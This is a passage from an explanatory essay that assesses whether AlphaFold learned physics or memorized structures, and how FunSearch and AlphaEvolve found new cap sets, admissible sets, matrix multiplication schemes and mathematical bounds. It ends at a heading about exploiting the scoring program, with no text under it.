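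They then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins from outside the training data. AlphaFold succeeded on one, the protein whose switching region most resembled that of a known fold switcher. One of the six failures is uncertain because experimenters had determined the structure of that protein, BCCIPα, only when it was attached to another protein. On its own, it might take the shape that AlphaFold predicted.

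Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's scoring method to 76 fold switchers, supplying each fold in turn as a template. The method gave the more stable fold the higher score 50% of the time, no better than chance. This comparison is much harder than ranking decoys, since the protein adopts both folds and a binding partner or a change in temperature may reverse which one is more stable. A scoring function could separate good decoys from bad ones and still not be precise enough to rank these folds.

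A test on RfaH, a bacterial protein, gives more specific evidence of memorization. In the laboratory, one region of RfaH forms helices when attached to the rest of the protein but flat sheets when isolated. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of this region alone, without an alignment of related sequences, and stopped it after one pass. All 25 predictions had helices, matching the whole protein's structure in the training data. An energy function should have favoured sheets for the isolated region.

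Defenders of the energy account reply that AlphaFold may have received too little evidence for the second fold. But another method had found signs of both folds in the alignments for 56 of the 92 proteins, and AlphaFold still missed one fold for 35 of them. Better inputs sometimes help. *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* reports predicting both folds of KaiB, a protein in the biological clock of certain bacteria, by repeatedly selecting the parts of the alignment that gave higher-scoring predictions. This result does not settle the dispute, because Chakravarty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method's KaiB predictions from single sequences, which suggests that the network had memorized the structures.

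A more direct test is to keep structures out of the training data. Schafer and Porter (2025) did this in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, using CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network that its developers had trained on a smaller set of structures. They concluded that training structures account for some of AlphaFold's successes. The weakness has persisted in later systems. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that deep-learning models still tend to predict one dominant shape.

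### Mutated binding sites and damaged sequences

AlphaFold 3 and similar systems can predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these co-folding models by changing a binding site so that the ligand should no longer fit. Their main example was the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touched ATP and ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would remain bound.

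| Change to the binding site | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All place ATP in the site |
| All 11 become glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | All keep ATP in the site |
| All 11 become phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0.00 | Two keep ATP entirely in the site and the others stay biased toward it |
| Each becomes an amino acid with dissimilar properties | 0.00 | ATP stays in the original site |

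The glycine result is a minor failure, because ATP was also bound 42% of the time in the simulation. The other two failures are serious, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, which was not. Three of the four models again kept the ligand in nearly the same position after every change. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of 285 complexes. Where it had originally placed the ligand correctly, it kept the same placement more than half the time after each type of change.

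The models did respond somewhat when the researchers changed the ligand instead of the protein. As they replaced ATP's negative phosphates with more and more positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the site, while the other two models barely moved it. The researchers also added methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding. Chai-1 removed the ligand from the site after the first methyl group, which the researchers counted as the expected response. But in their simulation, the ligand with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and it mostly left only after the second was added.

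Masters and colleagues offer a mundane explanation for much of this. When someone changes 11 amino acids, a database search will probably return the same relatives and templates as before, so most of the model's evidence still describes the original protein. The failure would then be partly due to the network's inputs rather than to what it learned. But the network also receives the altered sequence and could in principle have used it to override the other evidence.

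In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced 5% to 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins, choosing substitutions likely to destroy the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. Its confidence fell slowly, from 0.73 with 5% replaced to 0.62 with 20% replaced, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. In 15 fold-switching proteins, they mutated regions that experiments had shown to trigger the switch, and the predictions again changed little.

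Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold relies heavily on memorized structures. But they also found that its predictions were just as stable under amino acid replacements for proteins with no close relative in the training data as for proteins with one, which makes it less likely that the network simply reproduces a close relative's memorized structure. The alignment of related sequences that AlphaFold takes as input may explain the stability instead. ESMFold, which uses a protein language model and no alignment, produced predictions that changed much more than AlphaFold's when the researchers replaced 20% to 40% of the amino acids, though differences in training could also explain this.

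It is also unclear what AlphaFold should have predicted. Many of the damaged sequences would probably not fold at all, but these systems learn from proteins that did fold, and they always output a structure. The only signs of a failure to fold are low confidence or a disordered shape. The researchers did not measure the structures of the altered proteins, so the experiment shows that AlphaFold is insensitive to damage but does not establish the correct prediction in each case.

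### How far an approximation reaches

AlphaFold's energy function may be accurate only near the shapes of natural proteins, much as the rule that a spring's force is proportional to its stretch holds only for small stretches. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* found that AlphaFold's scores correlated with how strongly different partners bind the protein LC8. It concludes that AlphaFold probably learned an energy function that resembles nature's only near its low points. The study also notes that pooling results from different proteins can hide correlations that exist within each one. Pooling could explain some negative results, but not the chance-level result for fold-switching proteins, where each comparison was between two folds of the same protein.

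The approximation is good enough to be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites searches for new ligands in which AlphaFold 2's structures gave results similar in quality and number to those from experimental structures. *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* found that, for complexes of proteins with lipids (fatty molecules) that were absent from the models' training data, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed the lipid correctly more often than older methods did. When the benchmark also required structures to be physically valid, most of the AI methods did worse than AutoDock Vina, a traditional physics-based program.

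A larger test gave a less favourable result. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four leading methods on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training data ended, and concluded that the methods largely memorize how ligands sit in their binding sites. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) adds that prediction and design models do worse on longer proteins, although the same physics applies at any length. This is weaker evidence, because a longer chain has more possible shapes and may be harder to predict even for a program with the correct physics.

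The spring comparison explains the poor folding pathways and the heavily damaged sequences well, since both lie far from anything in the training data. It explains the result for RfaH, a natural protein, less well. AlphaFold 2 predicted a memorized shape for a region of RfaH that does not take that shape in isolation. Most plausibly, AlphaFold learned a real but local relation between sequence and shape, which evolutionary evidence and memorized structures often override.

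### Which explanation fits

A single AlphaFold prediction hardly counts as search, because the network refines one structure through a fixed series of steps instead of proposing and testing rival structures. If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, these steps move downhill on a learned energy surface, which is a short, local search from a starting point that the alignment supplies. Evolution arguably did the larger search, since the alignment records mutations that organisms survived. Training is also a search, for good values of AlphaFold 2's 93 million parameters, but this is true of every neural network.

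Human-level reasoning at scale doesn't fit AlphaFold either, so the serious candidate left is superhuman understanding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold does not derive structures from a compact symbolic theory of folding. That alone doesn't rule out understanding, because people also have skills whose principles they can't state. The altered binding sites are stronger evidence against it. A biochemist who knows why ATP binds in its pocket would expect it not to bind there once bulky groups fill the space, but the models often still placed it there. AlphaFold and its relatives predict the structures of natural proteins far better than any expert, but they can be worse than a competent student at predicting the effects of a drastic change.

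AlphaFold is therefore better described as an example of superhuman learning from data. It extracted an accurate rule from more examples than any person could study, and the rule is reliable mainly for cases like those examples. This description fits both AlphaFold's success on natural proteins and its weakness on antibody complexes and RNA, where evidence is scarce. The rule may still contain some physics. Superhuman understanding would be the better description if a system could predict more accurately than experts which unfamiliar mutations unfold a protein or switch its shape, and laboratory measurements confirmed the predictions.

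## FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces short computer programs that mathematicians have read and learned from. AlphaFold's learned rule, by contrast, is stored in 93 million numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. FunSearch's best-known results concern cap sets, where a simple program can check any answer exactly.

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Coordinates are added modulo 3, meaning that only the remainder after division by 3 counts. Three distinct points lie on a line exactly when they sum to zero, which means that in every coordinate their entries are either all the same or all different. The 81 cards in the game SET correspond to the points in dimension 4, and players look for such lines among them.

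The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set in dimension 2. There are four ways to choose three of them:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

No three of the four points sum to (0,0) modulo 3, so no three lie on a line. Adding any fifth point would complete a line. For example, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line because they sum to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

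Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to dimension 6. For dimensions 7 and 8, the table gives the largest sets anyone had found. Earlier records are as listed in Google DeepMind slides (2024).

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
| Largest cap set before FunSearch | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
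| FunSearch | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

### The growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast these sizes grow than about any one of them. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the growth rate, or capacity, is

C = sup c_n^(1/n),

the smallest number that is at least as large as c_n^(1/n) for every n. The points with no coordinate equal to 2 always form a cap set, and there are 2^n of them, so C is at least 2. It is at most 3, because there are only 3^n points. In 2017, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt published a proof that C is at most 2.756, which is still the best upper bound.

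Any cap set gives a lower bound on C, because the product of two cap sets is also a cap set. The product is formed by joining the coordinates of every point in one set to those of every point in the other. If three joined points lay on a line, their first parts would sum to zero, and so would their second parts. Three points in a cap set can sum to zero only if they are identical, so the three joined points would be the same point. Joining k copies of the six-dimensional 112-point set gives 112^k points in 6k dimensions, so C is at least 112^(1/6), or about 2.1955. More elaborate combinations had raised this bound to 2.2180 before FunSearch.

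### How FunSearch works

There are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 points in dimension 8, so a computer cannot try them all. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch instead looks for a program that builds the set.

People write most of the program that FunSearch uses to build cap sets. Their fixed part, called the skeleton, gives each point a priority, then goes through the points from highest to lowest, keeping each one unless it would complete a line with two already kept. The output is therefore always a valid cap set, however bad the priorities are. The language model writes only the priority function, a few lines of code that turn a point's coordinates into a number.

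The first priority function gives every point the same number. The skeleton then takes the points in numerical order and keeps exactly those with no coordinate equal to 2. In dimension 2, these are the four points above, and in dimension 8 there are 256. To improve on this, FunSearch repeats four steps:

1. It selects two existing priority functions, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the better one second, and adds an empty heading for version 2.
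2. The language model completes version 2. The researchers used Codey, a Google model trained on a large amount of code, and did not train it further on their problems.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash or take too long.
4. FunSearch stores the new function with its score, so that it can appear in later prompts.

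Evolutionary searches like this one can get stuck when all the stored programs become slight variations on one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

The priority function depends only on the point and the dimension, not on which points are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple functions worked so well, and they got no improvement from more complicated ones that used the current set.

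### The 512-point set

One of the programs built a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8. With the coordinates numbered from 0 to 7, a point's priority in this program depends heavily on whether coordinate 1 equals coordinate 7, whether 2 equals 6 and whether 3 equals 5. The researchers called each such match a reflection.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) explains how the researchers turned the program into an explicit description. They first looked at the points in the order the skeleton had added them. The first 128 had no zero coordinates, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had exactly five. They then used reflections to work out which points of each kind were in the set.

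The set contains every point without zeros that has at least two reflections. For instance, it contains (1,1,2,1,2,1,2,1), which has three, but not (1,1,2,1,2,2,1,1), which has one. Half of the 256 points without zeros are in the set. Points with zeros must satisfy further conditions on their reflections and on where their zeros are.

The 256 points without zeros form a cap set on their own, for the same reason that the 256 points without a 2 do. The new construction omits half of the points without zeros, which makes room for 384 points that contain zeros.

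The construction resembles the Hill cap, the known 112-point set in dimension 6. The Hill cap consists of 32 points without zeros, which can also be described by counting reflections, and 80 points with exactly three zeros. Codey may have seen descriptions of the Hill cap in training, but it cannot have copied a 512-point set that nobody had published. Ellenberg, who worked on FunSearch, said that "this idea of classifying by number of reflections is novel", according to Google DeepMind's slides.

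The 512-point set is a record for its dimension, but it does not improve the lower bound on C. The eighth root of 512 is about 2.181, which is less than the 2.1955 obtained from the Hill cap.

### Admissible sets

Mathematicians raise the lower bound on C by combining cap sets in a better way than simple multiplication. They divide the coordinates into blocks and prepare three sets of points for a block, a smaller one labelled 0 and two larger ones labelled 1 and 2. A list such as (0,0,2) assigns set 0 to the first two blocks and set 2 to the third. Using several lists together can give more points than using one, provided that points from different lists never form a line.

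An admissible set is a collection of recipes that meets this condition. In the version FunSearch used, each recipe has n entries, of which w are nonzero, and no two recipes have their nonzero entries in the same places. Any three recipes must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in any order. For example, (0,0,2), (0,2,0) and (2,0,0) form an admissible set. Because each choice of w positions can appear only once, an admissible set with n = 12 and w = 7 has at most 792 recipes.

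FunSearch found a full set of 792. The construction described by Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, shows what this does to the bound. Take blocks of 42 coordinates, with 112^7 points in each of the larger sets and three quarters as many in the smaller one. Each recipe has five zeros, so the total number of points is

792 × (3/4)^5 × 112^84 ≈ 188 × 112^84

in 12 × 42 = 504 dimensions. Multiplying 84 copies of the Hill cap would give only 112^84 points in the same number of dimensions. Taking the 504th root raises the bound from 2.1955 to 2.2184, just above the previous record of 2.2180.

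The larger improvement came after researchers read the program and noticed a symmetry in how it used remainders on division by 4. The program treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and the researchers confirmed that rotating the entries within any group left the whole admissible set unchanged. They had made the code easier to read by running FunSearch again with a score that penalised functions for giving high priority to recipes the skeleton had to reject.

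The researchers guessed that larger admissible sets with this symmetry existed and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. Each group of three entries then has seven possibilities instead of 27. For n = 24, this reduces the number of candidate recipes from about 282 billion to fewer than six million, before applying the restriction on w. The bounds rose as follows.

| Lower bound on C | n | w | Recipes | Source |
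|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2180 | 11 | 7 | 330 | Tyrrell, 2022 |
| 2.2184 | 12 | 7 | 792 | FunSearch |
| 2.2194 | 15 | 10 | 3,003 | FunSearch, symmetric sets |
| 2.2200 | 21 | 15 | 43,596 | FunSearch, symmetric sets |
| 2.2202 | 24 | 17 | 237,984 | FunSearch, symmetric sets |
| 2.2203 | 27 | 19 | 1,270,863 | Zhai and colleagues, symmetric sets |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the rise to 2.2202 the largest in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound of 2.756. In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), Tyrrell had already calculated that this method, with the same six-dimensional cap sets, could not give a lower bound above about 2.233, even if every possible admissible set existed. Tyrrell did not expect finding more admissible sets by computer to increase the bound significantly.

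### How much searching it took

The main results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. Only four of 140 runs found the 512-point set. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding it. Admissible sets were much easier to find. All 15 reported runs beat the old bound on C, and three of the five runs for n = 12 found the full 792 recipes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that an experiment with two million samples would cost between $800 and $1,400.

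The FunSearch team tested the system's parts on the symmetric set with 3,003 recipes, running each version five times. The complete system found the full set in two runs, and the version with one program in each prompt instead of two found it in one. No run found it with a single island, without evolution or without the greedy skeleton. Removing evolution or the skeleton reduced performance the most. Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one, but these larger losses are more convincing.

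The researchers also tried replacing Codey with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. It did not find the full set in five runs, but it found sets large enough to improve on the old bound on C. Random changes to the code, made without a language model, did much worse. Every such run remained at least 240 recipes short after more than 50 million programs. The researchers also had to choose and tune the possible changes by hand, with some of FunSearch's best programs in mind.

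Conventional search did not match FunSearch's result either. Tyrrell had used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues split the problem into 1,024 cases and ran a leading solver on each for at least 50 hours. With Tyrrell's handcrafted restrictions, the solver found the set for n = 11 but not the one for n = 12, which FunSearch had found without being given any symmetry.

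### Later records

*X-evolve* reduced the number of calls to the language model. The model marks parts of its program that could take several values, and an ordinary search algorithm tries the combinations, so one program can represent about 10^15 variants. Zhai and colleagues raised the lower bound on C to 2.2203. In dimension 8, they found 512-point sets in three of five runs, each limited to 20,000 model calls, but found nothing larger.

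The comparison with FunSearch's four successes in 140 runs is not entirely fair, because the instructions for *X-evolve* suggested checking each coordinate against its mirror image, the pattern people had found in FunSearch's program. *X-evolve* also needs far fewer model calls, but not far fewer evaluations. On a related graph problem, it scored up to millions of programs, and its total number of evaluations was only slightly lower than that of a version that generated one program per call.

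Zhai and colleagues used the same graph problem to compare language models. A code model with 7 billion parameters reached the best known result after 796 calls on average, while Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, took 1,488. The only model that did not reach it was a small one that often failed to follow the instructions. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) likewise reports no consistent benefit from more expensive models in applications of FunSearch. Its FunSearch experiments, on a problem about permutations, cost roughly $10 in total. The paper also reports that programs evolved for one size of a problem usually do badly on larger sizes, although its permutation problem was an exception.

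### Search over short programs

These comparisons support superhuman search as the main explanation. Each section of the priority functions consists of ordinary loops, comparisons and arithmetic that a competent programmer could write, often with constants that nobody would think to justify. Weaker models also broke the old record. Human-level reasoning at scale fits less well, because FunSearch never produces an argument for why a priority function should work. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes the method as generating candidates and testing them, and notes that Codey reached a good function only through a long sequence of revisions.

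The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) goes further in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, arguing that the results reveal nothing about the model's mathematical ability. He writes that a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use it in FunSearch, because nobody tells the model what the problem is. This seems overstated, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues state in a comment in their published skeleton that the priority function is for adding elements to a cap set, and the prompts follow the skeleton's structure. But they believe the model made little use of such context, and they describe the model as a source of varied, valid programs with occasionally interesting ideas.

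A search over programs also explores different candidates from a search over sets of points. The admissible set for n = 24 has 237,984 recipes, but a program of a few lines generates it. A short program has no room to list exceptions, so it tends to produce sets with a regular structure. Fewer than 1% of full admissible sets for n = 12 have the symmetry described above, yet all three that FunSearch found had it. Nobody had known whether the best cap sets have short descriptions, according to *AI Finds A Way*, and the approach could have failed if they did not. The team had first tried to build the sets directly with reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, but one member told Davis that this did not scale to large problems.

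Romera-Paredes and colleagues relate this advantage to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Davis objects that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, given an astronomical amount of time. A preference for short programs alone would favour that program. His objection is correct, but FunSearch also stops any program that runs too long, so it favours programs that are both short and fast.

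### The part people chose

People chose to have FunSearch build sets greedily and evolve a priority function, and they chose admissible sets as the way to improve the bound on C. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the fixed program skeleton leaves FunSearch to find the part that is usually hardest to think of. Davis replies that a good skeleton is harder to devise than a good priority function, and that this is why the researchers did not let the model change it. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole programs.

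Davis obtained figures for the best run on the symmetric set with 3,003 recipes, and they show how much the skeleton contributed. The starting function, which gives every recipe the same priority, was 1,161 recipes short. The gap was 468 after 840 model calls, 75 after 88,548, and zero after 1,732,100.

Under the construction described by Zhai and colleagues, the starting set of 1,842 recipes already gives a bound of about 2.2172, without any ideas from the language model during the run. This is just below 2.2173, the record before Tyrrell's work. The set after 840 calls gives about 2.2186, which beats Tyrrell's bound. If the best random-mutation run came close to its limit of 240 recipes short, it would have beaten Tyrrell's bound too. Most of the million or more later calls went into raising the bound from 2.2186 to 2.2194.

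However, this skeleton contained the symmetry, which people knew about only because an earlier FunSearch run had produced a program that used it. Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for noticing and exploiting it. That share seems too high, since without the search there would have been no symmetry to notice, but the step from one symmetric example to a general method came from human understanding. FunSearch had no procedure for checking whether a pattern in one program might hold in higher dimensions.

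The problem's history is weaker evidence of difficulty than its reputation suggests. Terence Tao once called it "perhaps my favourite open question", and press coverage of FunSearch often repeated the remark. Davis notes that Tao was mainly interested in how large cap sets could be relative to the whole space, a question that Ellenberg and Gijswijt's upper bound largely answered. Finding large cap sets in dimension 8 and slightly raising the lower bound are narrower goals. The lower bound had risen only from 2.2173 to 2.2180 in about two decades, but without a record of how many people tried to improve it, the slow progress could mean either that improvement was hard or that few people tried.

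## AlphaEvolve and its improved algorithms and bounds

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends FunSearch's method from one short function to whole programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system can edit hundreds of lines of code in any programming language. The system needs only thousands of samples from a language model, where FunSearch needed millions. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It has also improved bounds in geometry, analysis and number theory, although people have since improved on some of them.

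### Evolving whole programs

To use AlphaEvolve, a person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a scoring program that gives each candidate one or more numerical scores. The person can also add advice, equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve then runs a loop like FunSearch's, in which a language model revises earlier programs and the best results go into later prompts, along with their scores and the person's instructions. The model usually proposes edits that each replace one passage of an earlier program, rather than writing a whole new function. AlphaEvolve often tries the edited program on easy tests first, to spend less computing time on bad candidates.

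Novikov and colleagues used two models together. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many proposals quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones.

For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for the answer rather than build it directly. Each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One call to the language model can therefore start a computation that tests millions of candidates, as *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains. AlphaEvolve uses thousands of model samples where FunSearch used millions, but it doesn't necessarily search less, because the programs the model writes now do much of the searching.

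Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of the system on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On matrix multiplication, they tried removing each of the following:

- evolution, by always giving the model the original program
- problem-specific context in the prompt
- prompt instructions that the model itself writes and improves
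- the ability to edit the whole file, leaving only one function open to change
- the larger language model

Removing any of the tested components of AlphaEvolve made the average result worse, though only evolution and context were removed in the kissing number test. Each result is an average of three runs per target, so the ranking of the components is uncertain. The budget was also fixed, so the test can't show whether the small model would have caught up with more attempts.

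### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications of numbers, or eight when n = 2. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2 × 2 case with seven. Let a12 stand for the entry in row 1 and column 2 of the first matrix, and let b and c stand for the second matrix and the answer. Strassen's method first calculates seven products:

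- m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
- m3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
- m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

It then combines them by addition and subtraction:

- c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
- c12 = m3 + m5
- c21 = m2 + m4
- c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6

For instance, m3 + m5 = a11 b12 − a11 b22 + a11 b22 + a12 b22. The middle terms cancel and leave a11 b12 + a12 b22, the correct value of c12.

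The formulas keep the a's to the left of the b's, so they still hold when the entries are matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices using seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49.

To look for better methods, researchers write the multiplication rule as a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. For 2 × 2 matrices, the entry at position (i, j, k) is 1 if the i-th entry of the first matrix times the j-th entry of the second contributes to the k-th entry of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to a simple table built from three lists of coefficients, one for each matrix and one for the answer. The entry at (i, j, k) in this table is the product of the i-th number in the first list, the j-th in the second and the k-th in the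 third. For m3, the lists are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

A scheme is correct exactly when its simple tables add up to the full one. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of simple tables that can do this. For 4 × 4 matrices, the full table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, and a scheme with 48 multiplications consists of 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 numbers. Nobody knows the rank even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best known scheme uses 23 multiplications.

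DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for such schemes in 2022 without a language model. It treated the problem as a game in which each move subtracts one simple table from the full table, and the player tries to reach zero in as few moves as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes it as an adaptation of the game-playing system AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaTensor found a 4 × 4 scheme with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A scheme that works in that arithmetic can fail for ordinary numbers, because any even error counts as zero.

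### The 48-multiplication scheme

AlphaEvolve searched for matrix multiplication schemes by rewriting a program that looks for them. Novikov and colleagues started it with a standard program that fills the coefficient lists with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the difference between their sum and the full table. The scoring program ran each version from several random starts and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them. It also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that the final scheme was exact.

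Novikov and colleagues published one sequence of 15 edits, which includes adding random noise, penalising coefficients far from whole or half numbers, and softly limiting large values. Machine-learning engineers commonly use such techniques, but finding a combination that works takes a lot of trial and error.

The resulting programs improved the best known scheme for 14 matrix sizes. In this table, an m × n matrix multiplies an n × p matrix.

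| m, n, p | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3, 4, 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 93 | 93 |

Saving even one multiplication in a 4 × 4 scheme saves many more on large matrices. If the scheme uses r multiplications, applying it recursively to the blocks of an N × N matrix takes N^(log_4 r) multiplications. The exponent is about 2.807 for r = 49 and about 2.792 for r = 48. For N = 4,096, which is 4^6, the counts are 49^6 ≈ 13.8 billion and 48^6 ≈ 12.2 billion, a saving of about 12%. Theorists have proved exponents below 2.38 by other methods, but those methods save work only on matrices far too large for practical use.

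Schemes with 48 or fewer multiplications already existed for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, but they relied on the entries commuting, meaning that xy = yx. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd used the identity

x1 y1 + x2 y2 = (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) − x1 x2 − y1 y2.

Each of the 16 entries of the answer then needs two new products instead of four, which makes 32. The products x1 x2 depend only on a row of the first matrix and the products y1 y2 only on a column of the second, so another 16 products are enough for all the entries, bringing the total to 48. Matrix blocks generally don't commute, so the identity fails for them, and the scheme therefore can't be applied repeatedly. AlphaEvolve's scheme does not have this restriction.

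However, AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers, so even when the matrices are real, some of its multiplications are between complex numbers, and each of those takes at least three real multiplications. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed this drawback by changing coordinates to turn the scheme into one with 48 multiplications and only rational coefficients.

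People also helped AlphaEvolve find the scheme by using complex numbers in the starting program, as the published edits show, so AlphaEvolve did not have to introduce them. Novikov and colleagues say the problem of using fewer than 49 multiplications, over ordinary or complex numbers, had been open for 56 years. Those 56 years would be stronger evidence of difficulty if researchers had spent much of that time running large numerical searches over complex coefficients, but few could have done so before modern computers.

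Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to Google's computing systems. By Google's measurements, a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and faster code for one operation cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The scheduling rule is a formula with four terms. An engineer could have written it, but would have had little reason to choose it over thousands of similar formulas without testing them.

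### Results on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues, who include Terence Tao, expanded the list to 67 and reported failures as well as successes. They say the system matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. A single success rate would mean little because some problems were already solved, so a match was the best possible result, and others were conjectures that AlphaEvolve could affect only by finding a counterexample. The table gives examples of the range of results.

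| Problem | Best result without AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in dimension 11 (more is better) | 592 | 593 | Improved |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (smaller is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | Improved |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (smaller is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | Improved |
| Energy of 306 electrons on a sphere (smaller is better) | 43,862.56978 | 43,862.56978 | Matched |
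| Lower bound in the "beat the average" game (larger is better) | 0.4007 | 0.389 | Missed |
| Length of a sign sequence with discrepancy 2 (longer is better) | 1,160 | 380 | Missed |

The goal in the discrepancy problem is to find a long list of +1s and −1s. For every d, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on must never go above 2 or below −2.

AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs or to several conjectures about the roots of polynomials. It also missed some simple ideas. Its record packings of hexagons inside a larger hexagon were not completely symmetric, and Johann Schellhorn analysed and refined them by hand. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume AlphaEvolve will find every idea that seems obvious to a person.

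In a few cases, the mathematicians learned something from the constructions. In one problem about polynomials, the researchers thought they knew the exact range of constants for which an inequality held, and they tried to confirm it with AlphaEvolve. Its examples indicated that the range was larger. When the researchers examined the examples, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to sum to zero. They proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

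For another problem, AlphaEvolve found probability distributions that resembled bell curves with whole-number values. This pattern led the researchers to a theorem covering infinitely many cases. They proved one half of it with constructions inspired by AlphaEvolve and the other half with existing methods.

### Exploiting the scoring program

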